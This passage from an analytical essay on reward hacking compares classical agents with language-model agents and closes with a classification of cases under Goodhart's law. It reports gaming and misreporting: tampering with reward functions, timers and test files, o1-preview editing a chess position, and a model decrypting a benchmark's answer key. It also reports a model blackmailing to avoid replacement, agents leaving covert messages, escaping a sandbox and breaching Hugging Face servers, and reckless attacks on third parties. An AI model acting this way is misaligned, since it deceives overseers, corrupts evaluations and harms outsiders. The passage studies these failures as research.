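| Honest attempts keep failing | cheats once cheating looks more likely to score | cheats more as pressure builds, even at the same odds |
| The user permits it to give up | gives up only if that earns credit | often accepts |

### Tampering with the reward

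The best-known experiment on altering the reward is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the earliest, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested it on a task it had never trained on, in which it had access to a copy of its own code, including the function that computed its reward.

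The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of them it also hid the change. Turner's defence of the essay gives a lower figure, 8 in about 33,000. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At a rate of 0.14%, it would have done so about 137 times, so the first model's earlier training clearly made a difference. Later training the first model not to flatter users substantially reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

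Turner counts the low rate of tampering as support for the essay. A strict reward optimizer should have tampered far more often, because the researchers had told the model it was in training and given it a private scratchpad for making plans. However, a 2024 model may often have failed to see the opportunity, and runs in which it missed the opportunity are not evidence about its motives.

Agents have altered graders much more readily in coding tasks. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models habitually rewrote its test, and o3 disabled METR's timer. Both acts count as reward tampering. Under the employee model, they are like falsifying a timesheet, whereas rewriting one's own reward function is more like breaking into the payroll system. That would explain why agents often tamper with tests and timers but rarely rewrite their reward functions. However, the models and their training also differed,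 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Stakes and repeated failure

Evidence on stakes doesn't fully fit either model. o3 usually still planned to game METR's task when the prompt raised the stakes, although an employee who cared about the work should have been more careful. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied how much pressure to win the prompts described in Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. Claude and Gemini cheated less when the prompts described more pressure, the opposite of what the employee model predicts. Perhaps describing pressure in a prompt doesn't create it, or perhaps an urgent prompt makes a model more likely to treat the task as a test.

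Failure is easier to study because agents often cheat after honest attempts fail. But a reward optimizer also learns from each failure that honest work is unlikely to succeed. To separate the effect of pressure from the effect of this information, an experimenter would need to change the agent's internal state without changing its task.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) comes close to this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model and found a characteristic pattern of activations, or vector, for each emotion. Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations as it works.

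One experiment gave the model programming tasks with requirements it could not honestly meet. In one task, it had to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Its correct program was too slow, but it noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a fast program that worked only for lists with that property. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low at the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

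Steering showed that the vector affected behaviour rather than just accompanying it. As the researchers turned up "desperate", the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. Turning up "calm" lowered it. The model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated with "calm" turned down, but its reasoning sometimes stayed composed when "desperate" was turned up, even though it cheated just as much. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary from a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, calls it debatable whether such results can teach us about emotion in brains.

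The result supports the employee model less strongly if the vector represents something other than emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vector tracks whether the model can see a way forward. In Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the signal was high when the model had no path to success and dropped when it found one, even if the path was an exploit. The paper also argues that real desperation should have produced visibly desperate text, but this argument is weak, since people can be desperate and composed. The first argument is more serious. If "desperate" means "no honest way to succeed", then turning up the vector gives the model false information about its prospects, and a reward optimizer would respond by cheating too.

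*Breaking Bad* (2026) built a vector for a task going badly and steered the model against it in a setting where the model otherwise cheated 97% of the time. The paper then split the vector into a part related to mood and a part related to the state of the task.

| Steering | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| none | 97% |
| random vector | 97% |
| towards or against nostalgia, as a control | 83% |
| against desperation | 64% |
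| against the task going badly | 39% |
| its task-state part alone | 70% |
| its mood part alone | 33% |

The mood part had a much larger effect than the task-state part, which favours the employee model over the purely situational reading. The evidence is ambiguous, because a direction associated with guilt or calm may also encode information about the situations in which people feel guilty or calm. Steering with nostalgia, which is unrelated to failing a task, lowered cheating by 14 points, so some of the effect of desperation may come from steering with any emotion.

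### Missing graders and permission to stop

Removing the grader should show what an agent does when it has no score to gain, but only if the agent believes the grader is gone. Mallen distinguishes two kinds of fitness-seekers. Some give their other motives more influence when they think they are in real use, while others always act as if they might be in training. The second kind would keep looking for a grader no matter how strong the evidence that there isn't one.

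This condition is hard to create with current models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, where an automated judge found internal evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Signs of grader awareness were rare in samples of real work from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is evidence against the idea that the agent always imagines a grader, though a model can think about graders without writing it down.

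Permission to give up reduced gaming in only some of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. Vaid's agents were all free to give up, but they cheated more after reading the sentence about how submissions are accepted. That sentence left the permission in place but made clear that only passing would earn credit, which should lead a reward optimizer to cheat more.

When permission to stop reduces cheating, either model may explain why. An employee might welcome relief from the pressure to succeed, and a reward optimizer might infer that the grader will now accept an honest report of failure. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by letting one group of agents stop for no credit and another stop for full credit. An employee under pressure should sometimes stop for no credit, while a reward optimizer should do so only when it expects cheating to earn nothing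 better.

### Wages, reputation and dismissal

The employee model is weakest on incentives. A bonus changes a worker's behaviour because the worker wants money and expects to receive it. Reward in training changes the agent's weights but is not a payment to anyone, and at inference time there may be no reward at all. The multitask calculation still describes which behaviour training favours, but it applies equally well to the CoastRunners boat. A language-model agent resembles an employee more than the boat does because of its knowledge of the job and its apparent response to pressure.

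An employee's effort has only a rough counterpart in a model, which doesn't get tired but can run short of time or tokens. Anthropic saw the "desperate" vector activate when Claude noticed, during a long coding session, that it was using up its token budget. The comparison is weaker still for reputation, because an agent's next user usually has no record of whether it cheated the last one. Developers may retrain or withdraw a model that cheats too often, but only something like Mallen's influence-seeker would have a reason to care.

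There is some experimental support for the idea that fear of dismissal drives misbehaviour. In another of Anthropic's tests, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of cases. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely behaves this way, and most reported gaming happens without any threat to the model, so this fear can't be the usual cause of gaming.

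Guilt may even encourage cheating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say it helps keep the carrier away from the vase. But *Breaking Bad* found that representations of guilt, shame and remorse rose along with the vector for a task going badly, and that steering against the mood part of that vector reduced cheating. The guilt may be more about failing the task than breaking the rules. People who took METR's tests with real wages at stake rarely cheated as the models did, so comparing the models to ordinary employees makes them look more restrained than they are.

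### Mixed accounts

Anthropic's explanation for the emotion vectors is that developers train a language model to play an assistant but can't specify how it should behave in every situation, so the model falls back on what it learned about people from human text. That text describes many students and workers who cheat when they are about to fail, and a model could reproduce this pattern without having a salary to lose. If this explanation is right, the employee comparison should hold best in situations that people often write about, and there is no reason to expect it to hold when an agent can edit its own reward function.

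The same agent could also pursue a grader's approval. Mallen expects real fitness-seekers to have impure motives, and describes one hybrid that is easy to mistake for an ordinary assistant. It thinks of itself as helpful and tries to do what the user wants, but training has taught it that users want whatever earns reward. It would game tasks much as a reward-seeker does, but might stop if someone convinced it that the user objected. This is consistent with models that stop gaming when a prompt names and forbids the exploit, but not with o3 in METR's experiment, which kept planning exploits after the prompt told it not to cheat.

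A mixed account fits the evidence better than either model alone. The belief-editing results are hard to explain unless the agent is partly pursuing what the grader rewards, and the steering results are hard to explain unless something like pressure also acts on it. Beliefs about the grader may determine what the agent counts as success, while pressure may determine how far it will go to succeed. The conscientious worker in the table is similar, since the bonus and the worker's own standards both affect how the worker spends the hours.

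Combining the two experiments would test this. Researchers could first teach a model that its grader rewards honest reports of failure, then turn up the "desperate" vector during an impossible task. If pressure strengthens the pursuit of whatever the grader rewards, the model should report failure more often. It should instead cheat more, despite the lower reward, if pressure triggers a habit of cheating learned from human text.

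## Closed simulators and open computing environments

An agent can only take the shortcuts that its environment makes available. Classical agents usually learned in closed simulators that their designers had built or adapted to train them. Language-model agents usually work on computers with files, programs and often an internet connection, most of which people built for other purposes.

| Part of the setting | Closed simulator | Computer with tools |
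|---|---|---|
| Actions | a list that the designer wrote | any command that the agent's permissions allow |
| Observations | what the designer passes to the agent | files, error messages, web pages, sometimes the tests themselves |
| Grader | runs out of the agent's reach | may share a file system with the agent, or read files that the agent can edit |
| Reset | restores everything between episodes | restores the workspace, but not shared services or outside websites |
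| People affected by an exploit | only the experimenters | possibly users, other companies and the public |

A language model also chooses from a fixed list of actions, the tokens in its vocabulary, but a string of tokens can spell out any program, so a designer can't check the possible actions one by one. Designers instead rely on permissions that control, for example, which files an agent may change and which addresses it may contact. In the environment that OpenAI used for evaluations until July 2026, an agent could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software, while separate controls limited its network access.

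Let $\Pi_{\text{closed}}$ be the set of policies that an agent could follow in the simulator, and suppose that $\Pi_{\text{open}}$ contains all of these and more. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{open}}} J_R(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{closed}}} J_R(\pi)$$

Extra actions can't lower the best attainable proxy score or the best attainable true score, and developers give agents tools to raise the true score. But the policy with the highest proxy score may now be one that doesn't advance the true objective.

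### Chess with and without a command line

A classical chess program receives a position and returns a legal move. It may learn traps that work against a particular opponent, but it can't give itself an extra queen, because the simulator has no such action. If its reward is 1 for a recorded win and 0 otherwise, it can get reward only by winning a game.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested what language models do in a chess game when they can also access the game's files. According to TIME, it set seven models against Stockfish, a much stronger chess program, and gave them a scratchpad for their reasoning. Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model in January and February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview)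 did not try to cheat without a hint from the researchers.

While losing one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file storing the pieces' positions, and Stockfish resigned. In an earlier trial, o1-preview had altered the stored game in all five runs. The Decoder quotes the prompt from that trial: "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine". This wording would have been harmless in a closed simulator, where an agent can win only by following the rules.

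About one in six of o1-preview's attempts to cheat succeeded. If its chance of winning an honest game was one in 10,000, which is only a guess, attempting to cheat made a recorded win about 1,600 times as likely. An agent with the same goal and prompt but limited to legal moves would have lost.

Under the earlier definition of reward tampering, editing the position counts as tampering with the reward function's input, because the model changed the board but not the rule for deciding the winner.

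The rates are approximate. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, pointed out that companies change their models without announcing it. Palisade excluded its preliminary tests, in which o1-preview cheated more often, because the rate later dropped. R1 had less time to think because its servers were overloaded, so its measured success rate is probably too low. Cheating also didn't follow a steady trend across models, since o1 and o3-mini never cheated but the later o3 usually did. And because Stockfish was practically unbeatable, the experiment doesn't show how often models would cheat in a game they could win.

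### Finding the answers

An agent can also game a test without changing any files. BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts on the web, where its encrypted answers can also be found. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes recovered these answers. According to The Decoder, the model first searched for the fact as intended, then treated the question's unusual structure as suspicious, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

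Protecting the grader would not have prevented this, because the model never touched the grader. The benchmark's designers could not have cut off internet access either, because the task was to search the web. In a simulator, by contrast, the designer decides what the agent observes and can leave the answers out.

The answer that Opus 4.6 decrypted provides no evidence of skill at searching, even though one could argue that the model followed the benchmark's instruction to find the answer online. The key was encrypted, a clear sign that the benchmark's designers did not want anyone to read it. The model also used prior knowledge of tests to infer from the form of a question that it was taking one, which a classical agent without that knowledge could not have done.

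Less elaborate retrieval is much more common. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Rogero reports that the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful repairs as known solutions that Claude had retrieved instead of derived. A working programmer would be right to use a published fix, so the same act can be good work for a user and gaming in a benchmark. Whether it counts as gaming depends on the designer's purpose, which the agent may have to infer.

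### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone without internet access, but the agents shared a service for installing software, which they used to leave one another messages and to reach the internet.

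Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

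Impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they were allowed more reasoning.

The agents had never seen the grader. They read ExploitGym's published paper and code and worked out how to produce a correct flag without exploiting the intended flaw. They also concluded from these sources that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not. Most of the agents already had the flag they needed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

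The two investigations give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could deceive it, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The second account better fits the messages OpenAI itself quotes, in which agents worry that a correct flag will not be enough.

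OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking and illustrates it with the CoastRunners boat. The comparison fits the agents' use of flags they had not earned, which would have scored well, but it doesn't fit the break-in. The boat kept circling because circling earned points, whereas the agents continued an attack that earned nothing because of a false belief they had formed by reading. A classical agent can also overestimate a strategy, but further training usually corrects the estimate. A developer who checked only for suspiciously high scores, as METR did on RE-Bench, would have caught the use of unearned flags but missed the attack.

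Wijk and colleagues describe agents that sacrificed their own scores by running experiments likely to ruin their tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat. An agent pursuing only a high reward for its own episode would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on shared tasks, and it suspects that the habit of cooperating spread to agents that were supposed to be separate.

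The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. That figure is weak evidence about agents that never found the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in total. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models under investigation.

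In a classical experiment, the simulator resets for each episode, and parallel copies of an agent can't communicate unless the designer connects them. In the OpenAI incident, an agent left the first note in May, during a training run, and others found it. Early in July the agents' activity crashed the software service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. By July 8 agents had found another way to leave notes. The research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced this kind of communication, an effect that rebuilding the service could not undo.

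A reset also could not undo the effects on Hugging Face. The agents had run code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the break-in before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was responsible.

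Opportunity alone doesn't explain such an attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of it and tested eight production models, none of which attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to game its rewards attacked it in 38% of runs. The exploits were easy, so the difference probably reflects willingness more than skill.

### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

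In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the boundary around a test also failed. Each prompt stated that the Claude model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected. No prompt listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. Two of the incidents were described earlier: Claude Mythos 5's upload to PyPI and Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company with a familiar name.

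In one case, an internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours. The model ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into a third party's system and stopped only when it recognized the name of a real company. It may have stopped by luck, because when Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. But when researchers offered it a penalty-free way to end a broken task, in every rerun it gave up within four turns of losing its target.

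In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information.

These cases are better described as recklessness than as gaming. Each exercise asked the model to capture a flag by hacking. Some of the models tried to give up, but Anthropic found no sign that any of them pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The models did not attack a grader or hide what they had done. Even the malicious package may have been close to the intended solution, because a document in the exercise described a fictional user who regularly installed a package of that name. The problem was the harm to outsiders, much as the box-carrying robot broke a vase that its reward function did not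 mention. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also harmed outsiders, but they did so to deceive a grader.

The two problems may still share a cause. Anthropic suspects that exploits learned in flawed training tasks are the main reason some of its models are more willing than others to break out of a sandbox. Training in simulations may also have contributed. In one training task, Mythos 5 found a colleague's credit card and used it without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. This was correct, and nobody lost any money. But a model trained mostly in sandboxes may come to assume, whenever it is unsure, that its actions harm no one.

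The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained reckless or dishonest acts that it excused in this way, and the rate fell during training. Anthropic did not find a definite root cause. This kind of harm can also occur without misconfiguration. In a UK AI Security Institute test covered in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it still took unauthorized actions.

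### Simulator bugs

Even before language models, classical agents did things their designers had thought impossible. Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors in simulated physics, and the Q\*bert agent found a bug that the game's developers had not known about. A closed simulator is therefore closed only if its code is correct.

The boat and the Hugging Face agents also differ in both the kind of agent and the kind of setting. Examples from earlier sections help to separate these two differences.

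| | Closed simulator | Computer with files |
|---|---|---|
| Classical learner | a boat circles in a lagoon for points | an evolved program deletes the answers to its tests |
| Language-model agent | a model trained on Boat Race earns points without completing laps | o1-preview edits the stored chess position |

The evolved program tampered with its grader without any prior knowledge of graders, because its designers had left the answers in files it could delete. A language model confined to a gridworld can't tamper with anything. The opportunity to tamper therefore comes from the setting, and prior knowledge isn't strictly necessary.

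An agent's knowledge determines how much of that opportunity it can use. A single random edit was enough to delete the files, but random search would essentially never break into another company. The difference is enormous but still one of degree, because both kinds of agent exploit something the designer overlooked.

A simulator bug affects a classical reinforcement-learning agent's policy only after the agent has triggered the bug and received a score. A language-model agent may act on a description of a grader it has read, even if that grader has never scored it, and the description may be wrong.

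Gaming in an open computing environment can also have consequences that outlast the test. When Sims's creatures exploited the physics, he could correct the simulator and run it again, and nobody outside the experiment was affected. Hugging Face could repair its servers, but restarting the test would not delete the agents' copies of its private code. This difference comes from the setting rather than the learner, so a classical agent connected to real machinery could do lasting damage too. Language-model agents are in such settings more often because people want them to work on real computers.

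## Which forms of Goodhart's law are at work

Goodhart's law covers both a boat that circles in a lagoon and a chess player that edits the stored position. Each breaks the link between a score and what its designer wanted it to measure, but in a different way. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

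### The four variants

A designer, or a training procedure acting for one, can't observe the goal $G$ and so favours whatever has a high value of the metric $M$.

The regressional variant needs only noise:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

Selecting for a high $M$ also selects for a high $\varepsilon$. Suppose that $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that an item scores 4. The two parts have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the score. The general formula gives the same answer:

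$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = 4] = 4 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)} = 4 \times \frac{1}{1+1} = 2$$

The highest-scoring of 16 such items has, on average, a score of about 2.5 and a true value of about 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. More selection still raises the true value, but only by about half as much as it raises the score.

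*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. If every item is equally noisy, the correction lowers expectations but doesn't change which item ranks highest. It can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. An item that scores 3 on a test with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 2.4, so it is a better pick than the item that scored 4 on a noisier test.

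In the extremal variant, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range and stops tracking it at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In one, the world or the instrument behaves differently beyond some point $a$:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

An example of one form is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the other form, the designer fits too simple a rule. Suppose an answer of $L$ words is worth $L - L^2/1000$. For answers of up to 100 words, the second term subtracts at most a tenth of the first, so "longer is better" seems sound. But value peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000.

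The causal variant arises when someone acts on the system instead of just selecting from it. Three diagrams cover the main cases, where $X$ is another variable:

$$G \leftarrow X \rightarrow M \qquad\qquad G \rightarrow X \rightarrow M \qquad\qquad G \rightarrow M \leftarrow \text{action}$$

In the first diagram, the goal and the metric share a cause. Two school tests may agree partly because some pupils are good at taking tests, and a teacher who coaches all pupils in test-taking weakens that agreement. In the second, knowledge leads to right answers, which lead to marks, so handing out the answers raises marks without adding knowledge. In the third, the teacher changes the marks. None of these needs an extreme score, since changing a mark from 50 to 60 breaks the link just as changing it to 100 does.

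The adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant model the bounty as adding the metric to what the breeder already wanted:

$$G_{\text{agent}}^{\text{new}} = G_{\text{agent}}^{\text{old}} + M$$

The second party can also exploit a metric that nobody meant as an incentive. For example, Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings.

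### Whether noise alone can do harm

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, because the metric gets no worse as selection continues. The example above supports this objection, since an extra point of score is worth half a point of true value at any level.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, the top scorer among many items is usually the one with the largest error. When errors are independent of true value, that item's expected true value is only average, so true value first rises as selection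 gets stronger and then falls back toward the average.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can know in advance how heavy the tail of the error is. But the tail could also be thin, so the argument supports limiting optimization more than it supports predicting that optimization will do harm.

### Why harmless proxies are rare

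Any of the four variants could produce the reversal that Skalse and colleagues call hackability, in which one policy beats another on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. They prove that when policies can act at random, only trivial or equivalent pairs of reward functions avoid this reversal. The cleaning robot's owner could safely leave the kitchen out of the reward because that example doesn't let the robot act at random.

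Their argument for policies that can remember an initial coin flip goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable, and take a policy that is best on both functions and one that is worst on both.
2. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both values rise in a straight line.
3. For any other policy, find the mixture $\alpha$ that matches its proxy value and the mixture $\beta$ that matches its true value.
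4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one function and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable after all.
5. So $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, which means that the two functions rank all policies identically.

In the cleaning robot example, the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, while the owner also values the kitchen at 1. Cleaning only the attic and bedroom gets the full proxy value of 2, so $\alpha = 1$, but a true value of 2 out of 3, so $\beta = 2/3$. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 5/6 and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy value of 1.67 and an expected true value of 2.5. Switching from this policy to cleaning only the attic and bedroom raises the proxy value to 2 but lowers the true value to 2.

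The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Finding it can require knowing the goal precisely. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 per room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, that reward will lead the robot to choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over the kitchen alone.

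Language models sample their tokens from a probability distribution, so they are closer to the theorem's case of stochastic policies, although no network can represent every policy. The theorem also counts reversals between the proxy and true rewards that no optimizer would encounter. For example, a dishwashing agent that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy score and a high true one, and Skalse and colleagues accept that such cases are not a concern.

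### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimized against a proxy. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large reward model.

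If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak comes at about 150 candidates, and true reward is back where it started only at about 24 million. The researchers chose the first formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

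Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so true reward fell more slowly. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. But in the traffic simulations described earlier, larger networks gamed their rewards more, so the effect of ability varies between settings.

Gao and colleagues classified their results using the four variants of Goodhart's law. They attributed the shortfall in $\alpha$, the difference between the early slopes of proxy and true reward, to the regressional variant. Normally distributed noise can't make true reward fall, so they attributed most of $\beta$ to the extremal variant, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They acknowledged that heavy-tailed noise could also cause a fall. They expected causal effects to look like regressional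 ones in their data. They left out the adversarial variant because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

Two later studies refine this picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the data used to train the proxy matters. For $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

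$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Data therefore help very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. Experiments over that range fitted the square-root form well, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm reached 0.990, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

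The proof also helps to separate the variants. Its ideal proxy equals the expected true reward given the data, so optimizing that proxy harder never lowers true reward on average. A shortage of data alone can explain why true reward stops rising, but true reward falls only if the proxy is also overconfident about answers for which it has little data.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used them as graders in training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with a larger reference judge on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with judges that answered directly reached a higher peak Elo rating. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of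 training, while the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at 961.

This looks like an extremal failure, since accuracy on human stories was a poor guide to accuracy on the stories that optimization produced. But the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. All three studies used a language model as the true judge, and none can detect errors that the proxy and the true judge share.

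### Eight cases classified

In one case in the table below, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often in 2026. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality and gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on some of the resulting answers, which strengthened the habit.

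Gao and colleagues' classification of their own experiments is published. The other assignments are the author's own, and some are debatable.

| Case | How the score parted from the goal | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|
| The CoastRunners boat circles in a lagoon | extremal: points track progress in an ordinary race, but not at the highest scores | no |
| Simulated cars wait on the ramp | extremal: average speed tracks short commutes until cars stop merging | no |
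| A robot hand blocks the camera's view | causal: the hand changes the picture, which comes between the grasp and the verdict | no |
| An evolved program deletes the stored answers | causal: it changes the metric directly | no |
| Language models optimize a learned reward | regressional and extremal | no |
| OpenAI's models keep mentioning goblins | extremal: an occasional goblin may suit a playful style | no sign of it |
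| o3 disables part of METR's timer | causal: it changes the metric directly | plausibly |
| Claude Opus 4.6 decrypts an answer key | causal: it gets the right answer without the search | plausibly |

One might expect selection among samples to fail mainly in regressional and extremal ways, because a finished essay can't affect its own score, which means only noise and unusual essays can mislead the selector. The winner's curse that Khalaf and colleagues describe in best-of-$n$ sampling is the regressional variant. One might also expect agents that change tests or find answers to fail mainly in causal and adversarial ways, and the last two rows of the table fit this expectation.

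The evolved program is an exception because it arose through selection but failed causally. A candidate that runs while it is being scored can change the files around it, which an essay cannot do. The boat is also an exception, since it acted in its environment but failed in an extremal way. Whether a candidate can affect anything between the work and the score matters more than selection or agency. Eight well-known cases can't show how common each variant is, and tampering is probably over-represented because it is memorable.

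### When an agent counts as an adversary

The last column of the table is separate because "adversarial" describes agents, while the other three labels describe statistics or causes, a distinction that *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out. In a reply to the post, Manheim writes that failures involving several agents are all single-agent failures, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination. So the same case can have a causal mechanism and an adversarial origin.

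The evolved program had no goal, since its exploit began as a random edit. For o3 to count as an adversary, its training must have added the metric to its goals, as the cobra bounty did for cobra breeders. If training only strengthened a habit of editing timers, o3 had no such goal and the failure is purely causal. The optimizer model of the agent implies this goal, whereas the employee model allows but doesn't require it. The experiments that gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about its grader are good evidence that it had something like this goal in short coding tasks.

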